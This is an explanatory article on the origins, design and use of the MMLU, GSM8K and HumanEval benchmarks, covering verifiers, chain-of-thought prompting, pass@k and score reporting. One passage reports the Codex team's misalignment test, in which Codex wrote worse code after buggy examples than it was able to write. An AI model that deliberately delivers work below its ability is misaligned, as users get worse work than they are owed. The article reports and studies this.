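"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes high performance on the law and morality questions as crucial if future systems are to share human values. That claim makes a good score necessary for sharing those values, but not sufficient. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that people wrongly take a good score as a sign that a model has learned good values, and that the score doesn't show that the model is safe to use for making decisions.

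Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, which later helped make a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. That test's makers were more careful to say what a high score would not show. In a passage that the University of Sydney (2026) quotes, they write that high accuracy alone would not suggest that a model could do research on its own or had general intelligence.

The MMLU paper also predicted that the test would be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Its makers doubted that bigger models alone would reach it. By the estimates of the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much data, and people have written far less about specialist subjects than about everyday life. *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, a level that participants on the forecasting platform Hypermind had not expected until between June 2022 and June 2023. Leading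 models now score above 90%, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

In 2024 Hendrycks told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had never meant MMLU to be used for bragging rights. Roose's *A.I. Has a Measurement Problem* reports that Hendrycks had been alarmed by how quickly AI was improving and wanted other researchers to take it more seriously. He expected the test to have "another year or two of shelf life".

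Still, MMLU was easy to use for bragging. *Devising ML Metrics* advises benchmark designers to start with a test on which models do badly, include a human score for comparison, and report one overall number even when the parts are very different. MMLU fits all of this advice. Hendrycks argues for a single number because researchers are much more likely to use a benchmark that has one. But the blind spots MMLU was meant to expose are visible only in the scores for separate subjects. GPT-3's overall score of 43.9% doesn't show that the model did better in college medicine than in elementary arithmetic.

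## What was GSM8K designed to show?

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K to find out why large language models failed at multi-step arithmetic and to help researchers address the problem. GPT-3's low score in MMLU's Elementary Mathematics had shown the weakness but not its cause. The team also wanted to test a remedy, the verifier, and needed many problems to train it on.

GSM8K was designed to contain problems that involved no difficult ideas but that models still got wrong. The problems require nothing beyond early algebra, so a wrong answer was probably not due to a lack of knowledge, whereas a wrong answer to an MMLU question about virology might be.

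### Problems, solutions and a calculator

Existing collections of problems did not suit this purpose. MATH, a 2021 dataset, was so hard for the models of the time that progress on it was difficult to measure. AQuA-RAT had 100,000 problems, but many followed the same templates. Templates make a test too easy, because a model can learn one from the training problems and then fill in new numbers. MathQA, a corrected selection from AQuA-RAT, still had inconsistencies in about 30% of its entries.

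Surge AI told its writers not to reuse a setting. It also used software to compare every pair of problems and threw out those that were too similar. In one discarded pair, solvers had to find the price of some soda and water in one problem and the price of some pens and pencils in the other, using the same calculation. Other contractors re-solved every problem, partly to catch ambiguous wording. In one example, Nathan adds half of the 14 blankets in his closet to his bed, and each blanket warms him by 3 degrees. How much his blankets warm him depends on whether the bed already had a blanket on it.

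GSM8K has 8,792 problems, which the paper rounds to 8,500, and most are for training. Each comes with a solution in ordinary sentences, because Cobbe and colleagues thought this format would be more widely useful than bare equations and might help show how models work through a problem.

The solutions also contain notes for a calculator, which the team added automatically. For the baker's trays in the earlier example, a line with such a note would look like this:

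> She bakes 6*8 = <<6*8=48>>48 rolls.

A model trained on these lines learns to write the notes itself. During a test, software evaluates the expression inside the double brackets and inserts the result in place of the number the model would have written. This prevents arithmetic errors such as 6 × 8 = 46, but it doesn't stop a model from adding when it should multiply, so most of the remaining mistakes come from choosing the wrong calculation.

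### Why one mistake is enough

The models of 2021 wrote a solution from beginning to end and could not go back to correct it, so one wrong step usually led to a wrong answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it solves a problem with *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets 95% of steps right would therefore solve about 66% of eight-step problems (0.95⁸).

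Most of the test problems are shorter than that. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, counted the steps in all the official solutions. About three-quarters of the problems take four steps or fewer, only 20 take eight, and three take more than eight, despite the instructions to writers. Applying the formula to these counts gives the score that a model would get on the whole test:

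| Chance of getting each step right | Two-step problem | Eight-step problem | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 83% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 96% |

A model that is right four times out of five at each step would thus fail more than half of the test.

Real errors are not independent. In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to classify the faulty steps in a later model's solutions, and the most common kind was a step that was wrong because an earlier step was wrong. The formula can allow for this if *p* is the chance of getting a step right when all the steps before it are right. Variation between problems is a bigger difficulty. A model may understand some problems perfectly and misread others from the first sentence, in which case its score depends mainly on how many it understands.

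The obvious remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the written solutions. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. To reach the same score, the largest GPT-3 would probably need at least a hundred times as many training problems. The team called the parameter estimate a naive extrapolation, but it was a good reason to look for another method.

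### How the verifier worked

A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally. If each attempt has only a 3% chance of being right, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 95% of the time. The verifier was meant to pick out a correct answer from these attempts. OpenAI argued that checking a solution is often easier than producing one.

The method had four steps:

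1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, called the generator, by going through the training problems and their solutions twice.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, on these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is right.
4. For each test problem, have the generator write 100 new solutions, and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

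More passes through the same problems kept improving the generator's single best guess but made its attempts more and more alike. Its training was kept short so that the verifier would have different attempts to choose between.

The largest GPT-3 solved about 35% of the test problems with fine-tuning alone and 55% with a verifier added, according to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. By the simple formula above, this is equivalent to raising the accuracy of each step from 73% to 84%, although the verifier didn't make the generator any better at individual steps.

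In the team's most striking result, a generator with 6 billion parameters and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The team described the benefit as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. But if the computing needed to run a model is proportional to its size, the small pair used about seven times as much for each problem, because the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read them all, while the large model wrote only one.

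Verifiers also needed a lot of training data to outperform fine-tuning. With only a small part of the training set, they did no better than fine-tuning, probably because they memorized the right answers to the training problems and learned little about what makes a solution valid. The largest verifiers needed fewer problems to outperform fine-tuning than the 6-billion-parameter ones did.

The 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of solutions generated per problem rose to 400, and then it got worse. A larger set of solutions is more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the verifier rates highly. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote on the final answer among the solutions the verifier ranked highest. Using the top three to five worked best with 100 solutions, and about the top 30 with 3,200.

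"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also compares pairings of models of different sizes. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Since a verifier could be useful even when it was much smaller than the model it was judging, the paper suggests that it may often have relied on rough signs of quality rather than really checking the reasoning.

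### Right answers from wrong reasoning

GSM8K gives full marks for a correct final answer, even if the method is wrong. For example, if a pen costs 2 dollars, adding the price to the number of pens gives the correct total of 4 dollars for 2 pens, but the wrong total for 3. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that such solutions were also labeled as correct in the verifier's training data.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) measured how often models reach the right answer with a mistake in their reasoning. The team chose GSM8K because it includes written reasoning, and paid people to find the first serious mistake in models' solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, 14.0% from one of the best earlier systems contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.4% from the team's own best system.

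They also compared two ways of training. One system learned only from whether its final answers were right, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. The other learned from GSM8K's written solutions. Both used a verifier to choose among their attempts. Their final-answer error rates were almost equal, at 16.6% and 14.8%, but 12.4% of the first system's right answers had faulty working, compared with 4.4% of the second's. The last two percentages are rough, because the team checked only 200 solutions per system and the checkers often disagreed. Still, two systems with nearly the same GSM8K score can differ a good deal in how often their reasoning is sound.

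### How GSM8K became a test of reasoning

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found a way to get high scores on GSM8K without training a model on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they wrote eight simple word problems with worked solutions and put them before each test question. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answers to its example problems. The model imitated the worked solutions by writing out its own working before answering.

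The score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. That was just above the 55% OpenAI had reached by training GPT-3 on thousands of problems and adding a verifier, though PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues tested several explanations for why chains of thought helped, using LaMDA, a smaller Google model that scored 6.5% with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with chains of thought. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, to test whether it only needed more computation, and it scored 6.4%. They also put the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the worked examples only reminded the model of relevant facts, and it scored 6.1%. When the model wrote only an equation before answering, it scored 5.4%. The reasoning seemed to help because the model wrote it in words and before the answer.

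Chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains on problems that took several steps and that models mostly failed when they answered directly. GSM8K was full of such problems, which made it ideal for demonstrating the technique. But the technique did not help every model. A GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, because small models wrote fluent but illogical working. On a set of one-step problems, even the largest GPT-3 fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%.

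Wang and colleagues then replaced the verifier with a vote. Their method, self-consistency, has a model write 40 solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and the other 60% are spread evenly over five wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 12% of the votes, so the right one nearly always wins. If half of the attempts reach the same wrong answer, however, that answer will usually win.

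| Model | Answer only | One chain of thought | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |
| Codex (later version) | 19.7% | 63.1% | 78.0% |

The first two columns of scores are from Wei and colleagues, and the last is from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also report their own scores for a single chain of thought, which differ from those shown here by up to about three points. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%, and Codex was already close to that score at 78.0%.

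Verifiers could still outperform voting. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on 256 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model, voting scored 84.1% and a standard verifier scored 86.2%. But voting needed no extra training, and anyone with access to a model could try it.

These two papers changed what a GSM8K score meant. Cobbe and colleagues had used the scores to compare training methods, with every model trained on the same problems. Wei and colleagues used the test to show that large models could reason when prompted the right way, without using the training problems. Other researchers could now give the test to any model and treat the result as a measure of its ability to reason. The marking still took no account of the reasoning, but Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found that two had reached the right answer by coincidence.

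### Back to training

Researchers have since returned to GSM8K's training problems, mainly to study reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The verifier's score could serve as the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, using a standard verifier this way raised a model's GSM8K score from 77.9% to 81.8%.

*Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the trained verifier with a simple program that checks whether the answer is right, and named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). GSM8K suits this approach well because every answer is a whole number, which a program can check instantly. Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls GSM8K "The Hello-World of RLVR", after the trivial first program that beginners write in a programming language.

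Many of these studies use a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each receives a reward, here 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four solutions is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all four are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

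GSM8K is useful only for models that are neither too weak nor too strong. The model in *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), with 135 million parameters, solved 24 of the 1,319 test problems before reinforcement learning and only 16 after the longer of two runs. The paper hypothesizes that the model had too few successes to learn from. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports the opposite problem with 1.5-billion-parameter models from Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. They had effectively solved GSM8K during their original training, so they had little left to learn from it.

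Researchers also use GSM8K for inexpensive experiments on training methods. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes experiments that train a model on 747 of the written solutions and then use reinforcement learning on the rest of the training problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with 360 million parameters on the problems for 1,500 steps to compare how well different methods work when data are scarce. The scores of such small models are unimpressive, but the researchers only want to know which training method works better.

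Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used GSM8K to study how much a model has to change to get better at these problems. They froze all of a Qwen model's parameters, about 7.6 billion, and trained 13 additional numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%. When they instead trained the 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, the score rose only to 83%.

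Twenty-six bytes are far too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the training must have drawn on abilities the model already had. Morris and colleagues note that the original training of Qwen models may have included similar problems. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better arithmetic. Another table in the same paper, which takes its starting scores from earlier work, lists the same model at 88.2% before this training, perhaps because that work used a different procedure.

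Other results also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. DeepSeekMath's developers found that it improved accuracy by majority vote over many attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports a similar test on 200 GSM8K problems, with 256 attempts at each. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model solved every problem at least once. Afterwards it solved 97.5% of them, and the average number of different solutions per problem fell from about 149 to 22. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same loss of variety when they fine-tuned their generator for too long.

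Palandye and colleagues returned to the question of faulty reasoning by training a small Qwen model in two ways, rewarding it either for the right final answer or for each intermediate result that matched the official solution. Rewarding the steps gave the higher score, 63.7% against 53.8%. They also say in their abstract that it improved reasoning, but a sample of 45 problems in their detailed results suggests otherwise. Only 22% of the solutions from the model rewarded for steps were free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, compared with 40% from the model rewarded for answers.

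## What was HumanEval designed to show?

By 2021 OpenAI had trained Codex to write Python and needed to know how often its programs worked. HumanEval tests whether a model can write one function that does what its description asks. That skill is basic to tools like GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types and was powered by a related version of Codex. Chen and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3 could turn short descriptions into simple programs, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. They then trained models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub.

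### Marking code by its looks

A programming task has countless correct answers, whereas each MMLU or GSM8K question has only one, which software can check against an answer key. Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded a model's program by comparing it with a reference solution. Some counted only exact matches, while others used BLEU, a score designed in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU measures how many short runs of words in a text also appear in the reference.

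Take the earlier task of counting the words with more than n characters, with `return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)` as the reference solution. A model might write this instead:

```python
return sum(len(w) < n for w in words)
```

This counts the short words, so it is wrong, but it differs from the reference by a single symbol and gets a high BLEU score. A second model might write:

```python
total = 0
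for item in words:
    if len(item) > n:
        total += 1
return total
```

This is correct, but it has few runs of symbols in common with the reference and gets a low score.

The same thing happened with real models. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) gave examples of both kinds of error in programs translated between programming languages. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, ran their model's translations and compared the outputs with those of the original programs. Only 3.1% of its translations from C++ to Java matched the reference exactly, but 60.9% produced the same outputs as the originals.

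BLEU could also rank models in the wrong order. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and tested several models on them. On interview-level problems, a small version of GPT-2 had a higher BLEU score than the much larger GPT-Neo (29.7 against 29.1), although GPT-Neo solved more of those problems. Both models' BLEU scores went up as the problems got harder, while the share of problems they solved went down.

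Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's attempts at HumanEval and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Their evidence is a graph for four randomly chosen problems, in which the scores of right and wrong programs overlap heavily. They don't report how often a wrong program scored higher. But *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), a Google paper from the following month, also found little correlation between BLEU and success on a different set of Python problems. It points out that renaming the variables in a correct program can lower its BLEU score.

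*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure likeness better by also comparing the programs' grammatical structure and how data moves through them, and the new score agreed better with programmers' own ratings. Chen and colleagues thought that no comparison with a reference can allow for all the different programs that do the same job, so they chose to measure functional correctness instead. Their main argument was that programmers already judge code this way, since they usually write tests and check that new code passes them before adding it to a project.

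Most of the field now agrees. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for example, uses HumanEval's scoring method as its main measure and keeps CodeBLEU only for monitoring training, where a gradually changing score is easier to read than a pass or fail. Functional correctness has a weakness too, because tests check only some possible inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that HumanEval's tests let many wrong programs through.

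### The problems and the sandbox

The 164 problems vary a lot in difficulty. Codex had a 90% chance of passing on its first attempt when it had to add 1 to every number in a list, and a 17% chance when it had to add up the odd numbers in even positions. In another problem, Codex was given a function that scrambles text by rotating the characters in each group of three, and had to write one that unscrambles it. It got this right about once in 200 attempts.

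The tests are good at catching mistakes a reader might miss. One problem is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and its description specifies that 1 is not prime. Of the eight Codex attempts that Chen and colleagues printed, four fail because they treat 1 as prime, although they work for every larger number. In another problem, the function has to count the vowels in a word, counting "y" only at the end. All eight printed attempts are wrong: four count every "y", three never count it, and one always returns 0.

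The team wrote new problems to avoid contamination, since Codex had been trained on code from 54 million public GitHub projects. APPS, one of the few existing benchmarks that ran programs against tests, raised the same concern because some of its problems came from Codeforces.

Running thousands of programs that nobody has read is risky. A model trained on public code may have learned from malicious programs, and even an innocent mistake can delete files. OpenAI therefore ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. It used gVisor, which gives each program an imitation of the computer's resources, and firewall rules that blocked network connections. OpenAI's public software for running the test, *human-eval*, comes with the line that executes programs disabled, so that users will read a safety warning before enabling it.

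### How to calculate pass@k

Programmers often need several tries, and Chen and colleagues wanted a score that allowed for this. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues had used such a score in *SPoC* (2019), which turned line-by-line descriptions into programs. They counted a problem as solved if any of k programs passed, and their success rate rose from 25.6% to 44.7% when the system could try up to 100 candidates. But if testers generate only k programs for each problem, the result is either yes or no, and it can easily change when they rerun the test.

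Chen and colleagues generated more programs than they needed, 200 for each problem, and calculated what would happen on average if they picked k of them at random. Suppose there are n programs and c of them pass. The number of ways to pick k programs from n is C(n, k). The number of ways to pick k programs that all fail is C(n−c, k), because they must come from the n−c failures. The chance of picking only failures is the second number divided by the first, so:

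pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, every pick includes a success and the result is 1.

For example, suppose 3 of 10 programs pass. For one attempt, C(7, 1) = 7 and C(10, 1) = 10, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For five attempts, C(7, 5) = 21 and C(10, 5) = 252, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

The simpler formula from the earlier pass@5 example, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832, doesn't suit this case because it assumes that the model's true success rate is 30%. Here the testers know only that 3 out of 10 programs passed, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Using the simpler formula treats the ten programs as everything the model could write, and in effect allows the same failed program to be picked more than once.

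To see the effect, take a model whose true success rate on a problem is exactly 30%, so that its true pass@5 is 83.2%. Testers who generate ten programs won't always see three passes:

| Programs that pass, out of 10 | How often this happens | Chen and colleagues' formula | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
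| 4 | 20.0% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 100% | 99% or more |
| Average | | 83.2% | 76.0% |

The simple formula gives the true value when exactly three programs pass, but it is too low on average because unlucky samples lower the estimate more than lucky ones raise it. The other formula is too high when three programs pass, but it is unbiased, meaning that it is exactly right on average. This is because any five of the ten programs are independent attempts that all fail with probability 0.7⁵, and the formula averages over all 252 such groups.

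Chen and colleagues found that the simple formula's estimates were still too low when n was more than five times k, and that they rose as n increased. This bias matters when people compare models, because a developer could get a better score for the same model just by generating more programs.

The unbiased formula is now also used for mathematics problems and other tasks with several attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports that it becomes unstable when k is close to n, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends generating at least two to four times as many samples as k. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for pass@100, which just meets the lower end of that range. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes researchers who apply it to a single program and count test cases as attempts.

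### Temperature

Pass@k also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next piece of text. At a low temperature, a model's attempts are mostly small variations on its best guess. Raising the temperature makes the attempts more varied, but also makes more of them bad.

When a model gets one attempt at a problem, its best guess is usually the right choice, but variety is more useful over a hundred attempts because only one has to pass and near-copies of a wrong program don't help. With a Codex model of 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. "Program Synthesis with Large Language Models" reports the same pattern with Google's models, where higher temperatures already did better with ten attempts.

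Chen and colleagues chose the best temperature for each metric, so a model's pass@1 and pass@100 may come from different temperatures. Someone using Codex at a single temperature would not necessarily have got both scores.

### The first results

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (a commercial code-completion tool) | not given | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
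| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex (small) | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex (largest) | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for two of these scores: 11.4% for GPT-J with one attempt per problem and 70.2% for Codex with a hundred. GPT-3 solved almost none of the problems, though the version tested had 12 billion parameters, not 175 billion.

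Training on code clearly made a large difference. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on a general text collection that was 8% GitHub code, and GPT-J did slightly worse than a Codex model a twentieth of its size. Chen and colleagues had expected a model that started from GPT-3, which was already trained on English text, to learn faster and perform better than one trained on code from scratch. It learned faster, but its final results were no better.

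The results from a hundred attempts also show that Codex's chance of success varied from problem to problem. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in a hundred attempts, but it failed on more than a quarter. On the unscrambling problem, where each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would include a correct one about 39% of the time.

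The testers could use HumanEval's tests to find a working program among many attempts, but a programmer who asks Codex for a function usually has no tests for it. Chen and colleagues looked for another way to choose, using Codex-S, a version with extra training on standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of a hundred attempts was correct for 77.5%. When the team instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%, so most of the gain from a hundred attempts depended on having the tests.

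Extra training on single functions also raised Codex-S's HumanEval score about nine percentage points above Codex's. This gain had little to do with general programming ability. HumanEval asks only for single functions, whereas the GitHub files used to train Codex contain whole programs, settings and stored data.

Codex did much worse on the harder APPS problems, which mostly ask for a complete program. Given one example of the required format, it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems on its first attempt.

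### Limits that the Codex team described

Chen and colleagues wrote that a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course should solve more of the problems than Codex's 28.8%, even though the student would have seen only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of lines of code that Codex learned from.

They also found that Codex did badly on long chains of instructions. They tested it on artificial problems that strung together simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can combine two such operations can normally combine ten. Codex also lost track of which instruction applied to which variable. In one example, it had to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers. It never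 changed w, and it returned the product of only two numbers.

The team also asked Codex for code to set up encryption, and it frequently chose settings that experts agree are unsafe, such as keys that are too short. Larger models were not clearly better at this. HumanEval cannot measure this problem, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it, because a program with a weak key still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly.

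The team also tested Codex for misalignment, which they defined as a model being able to do what the user wants but doing something else. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 HumanEval problems, then tested Codex on 158 problems, putting either three correct solutions or three buggy ones before each problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

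Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex could have written better code but was continuing the text in the style it had been given. They thought confusion caused by the buggy examples was unlikely to matter much, because Codex had seen plenty of buggy code from GitHub. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its ordinary HumanEval score was lower than it could achieve with a better prompt.

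*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also warns that beginners might trust code because it looks right, and that Codex could reproduce prejudice. Given the opening of a function to classify people by race, Codex produced many completions that listed only "white", a few other groups and "other".

### What the problems leave out

Chen and colleagues wrote that programming involves "much more than synthesizing code from docstrings" (the descriptions inside functions). HumanEval gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, whereas a professional programmer usually has to find the right place for a change in a project with many files and avoid breaking anything else. Later benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problem reports from open-source projects, test more of these skills.

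HumanEval's descriptions are also clearer than most requests from customers or managers, and many include examples of the correct output. The Google team's experiment with 100 of its own problems shows how much this helps. After people edited the problems, mostly by adding missing details or correcting the tests, the share that the largest model could solve rose from 63% to 79%. Real requirements are often so vague that a programmer has to ask what the customer wants, and HumanEval doesn't let a model ask questions.

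HumanEval also doesn't cover what happens to code after someone has written it. Programmers spend much of their time finding bugs, updating old systems and talking to colleagues. Code that others will maintain has to be readable, but a HumanEval solution gets full marks even if nobody else can understand it. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists readability, ease of maintenance, security and efficiency among the qualities that functional correctness doesn't capture.

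Maintaining code also involves explaining it, and the team could not test explanations automatically. They trained another version of Codex to describe existing functions, then read 1,640 of its descriptions themselves and judged 20.3% to be correct. Some of the others, such as "I just found this function online," were unhelpful.

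## How did the three become headline figures, and where do they stand in 2026?

Developers adopted MMLU first, using its scores as evidence in an argument about how to train large models. They added GSM8K and HumanEval in 2022, and most major model announcements in 2023 and early 2024 gave scores on all three. By 2025, developers of closed models, which the public can use but not download, had mostly stopped reporting the original MMLU in their announcements, while developers of open models still reported it often.

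### From Gopher to PaLM

DeepMind tested Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model of December 2021, on 152 tasks, 57 of which were the subjects of MMLU. MMLU was more prominent less than four months later, when it was the only test with a score in the abstract of DeepMind's paper on another model, Chinchilla. DeepMind suspected that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and it trained Chinchilla to check. Chinchilla used about as much computing as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher.

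MMLU suited this argument because Hendrycks and colleagues had designed it to measure what a model learned from its training text, and Chinchilla had trained on far more text. In March 2022, Chinchilla also passed 63.4%, the score forecasters had predicted the best model would reach in June 2023.

Google's report on PaLM followed in April 2022, with results on all three tests. PaLM was nearly eight times as large as Chinchilla but scored only slightly higher on MMLU, at 69.3%. On GSM8K it scored 58% with chain-of-thought prompting and a calculator. Google's announcement compared this with the 55% that OpenAI had reached with a verifier, and with the 60% scored by children aged 9 to 12. The comparison with children made the result easy to understand, but it relied on OpenAI's small group of volunteers.

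PaLM did less well on HumanEval, solving 26.2% of the problems on its first attempt, while Codex had solved 28.8% with about a forty-fifth of the parameters. Google then trained PaLM further on code, which raised its score to 36.0%. A developer that wanted good scores on all three tests could not rely on size alone.

### The standard table, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 has two tables of test results. One covers mock versions of exams written for people, including the bar exam, the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination. The other covers seven tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, that OpenAI described as traditional benchmarks designed for language models. MMLU is in the second table even though many of its questions come from practice material for the kinds of exam in the first.

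The three soon became the minimum that a new developer had to report. When Elon Musk's company xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, its table had just four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and the harder mathematics set MATH. These gave one score for knowledge, two for mathematics and one for programming, and software could mark all four tests.

Most of these tables also compare the new model with its rivals. The easiest way to do that was to copy the rivals' published scores, which only works for tests that have been run on those rivals. Once OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, anyone who wanted to compare a model with GPT-4 had a reason to run the same three tests.

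The table below shows scores from developers' own reports. The brackets give the number of solved examples in the prompt and, where the developer stated it, the use of chain of thought (CoT). All HumanEval scores are for one attempt without solved examples.

| Date | Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% (5) | – | – |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6% (5) | – | – |
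| April 2022 | PaLM | 69.3% (5) | 58% (8, CoT, calculator) | 26.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% (5) | 92.0% (5, CoT) | 67.0% |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 68.9% (5) | 56.8% (8) | 29.9% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% (CoT, 32 attempts) or 83.7% (5) | 94.4% (vote among 32) | 74.4% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% (5) | 95.0% (0, CoT) | 84.9% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% (5) | 96.4% (0, CoT) | 92.0% |
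| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 88.6% (0, CoT) | 96.8% (8, CoT) | 89.0% |

The protocols for GSM8K differ most. PaLM had a calculator, Gemini Ultra's score came from a vote, and the Claude models saw no solved examples. Developers often list such scores side by side anyway. In Meta's report on Llama 2, an open model, the GSM8K row is labelled "8-shot", meaning eight solved examples, but it includes GPT-4's 92.0%, which OpenAI obtained with five.

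Developers could also choose which of a rival's scores to report. Google's headline MMLU score for Gemini Ultra was 90.0%, which critics disputed because of how Google had obtained it. Anthropic's table for Claude 3 instead listed Gemini Ultra at 83.7%, its score with the usual five examples, which also came from Google's report. Claude 3 Opus scored between the two, so the choice of figure determined which model ranked higher.

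The labels in these tables sometimes encouraged people to see the tests as school exams. Anthropic labelled MMLU "Undergraduate level knowledge" and GSM8K "Grade school math". The first label is only roughly right, since MMLU's questions range from elementary to professional level, and the second is right only about difficulty.

### Shared software and the Open LLM Leaderboard

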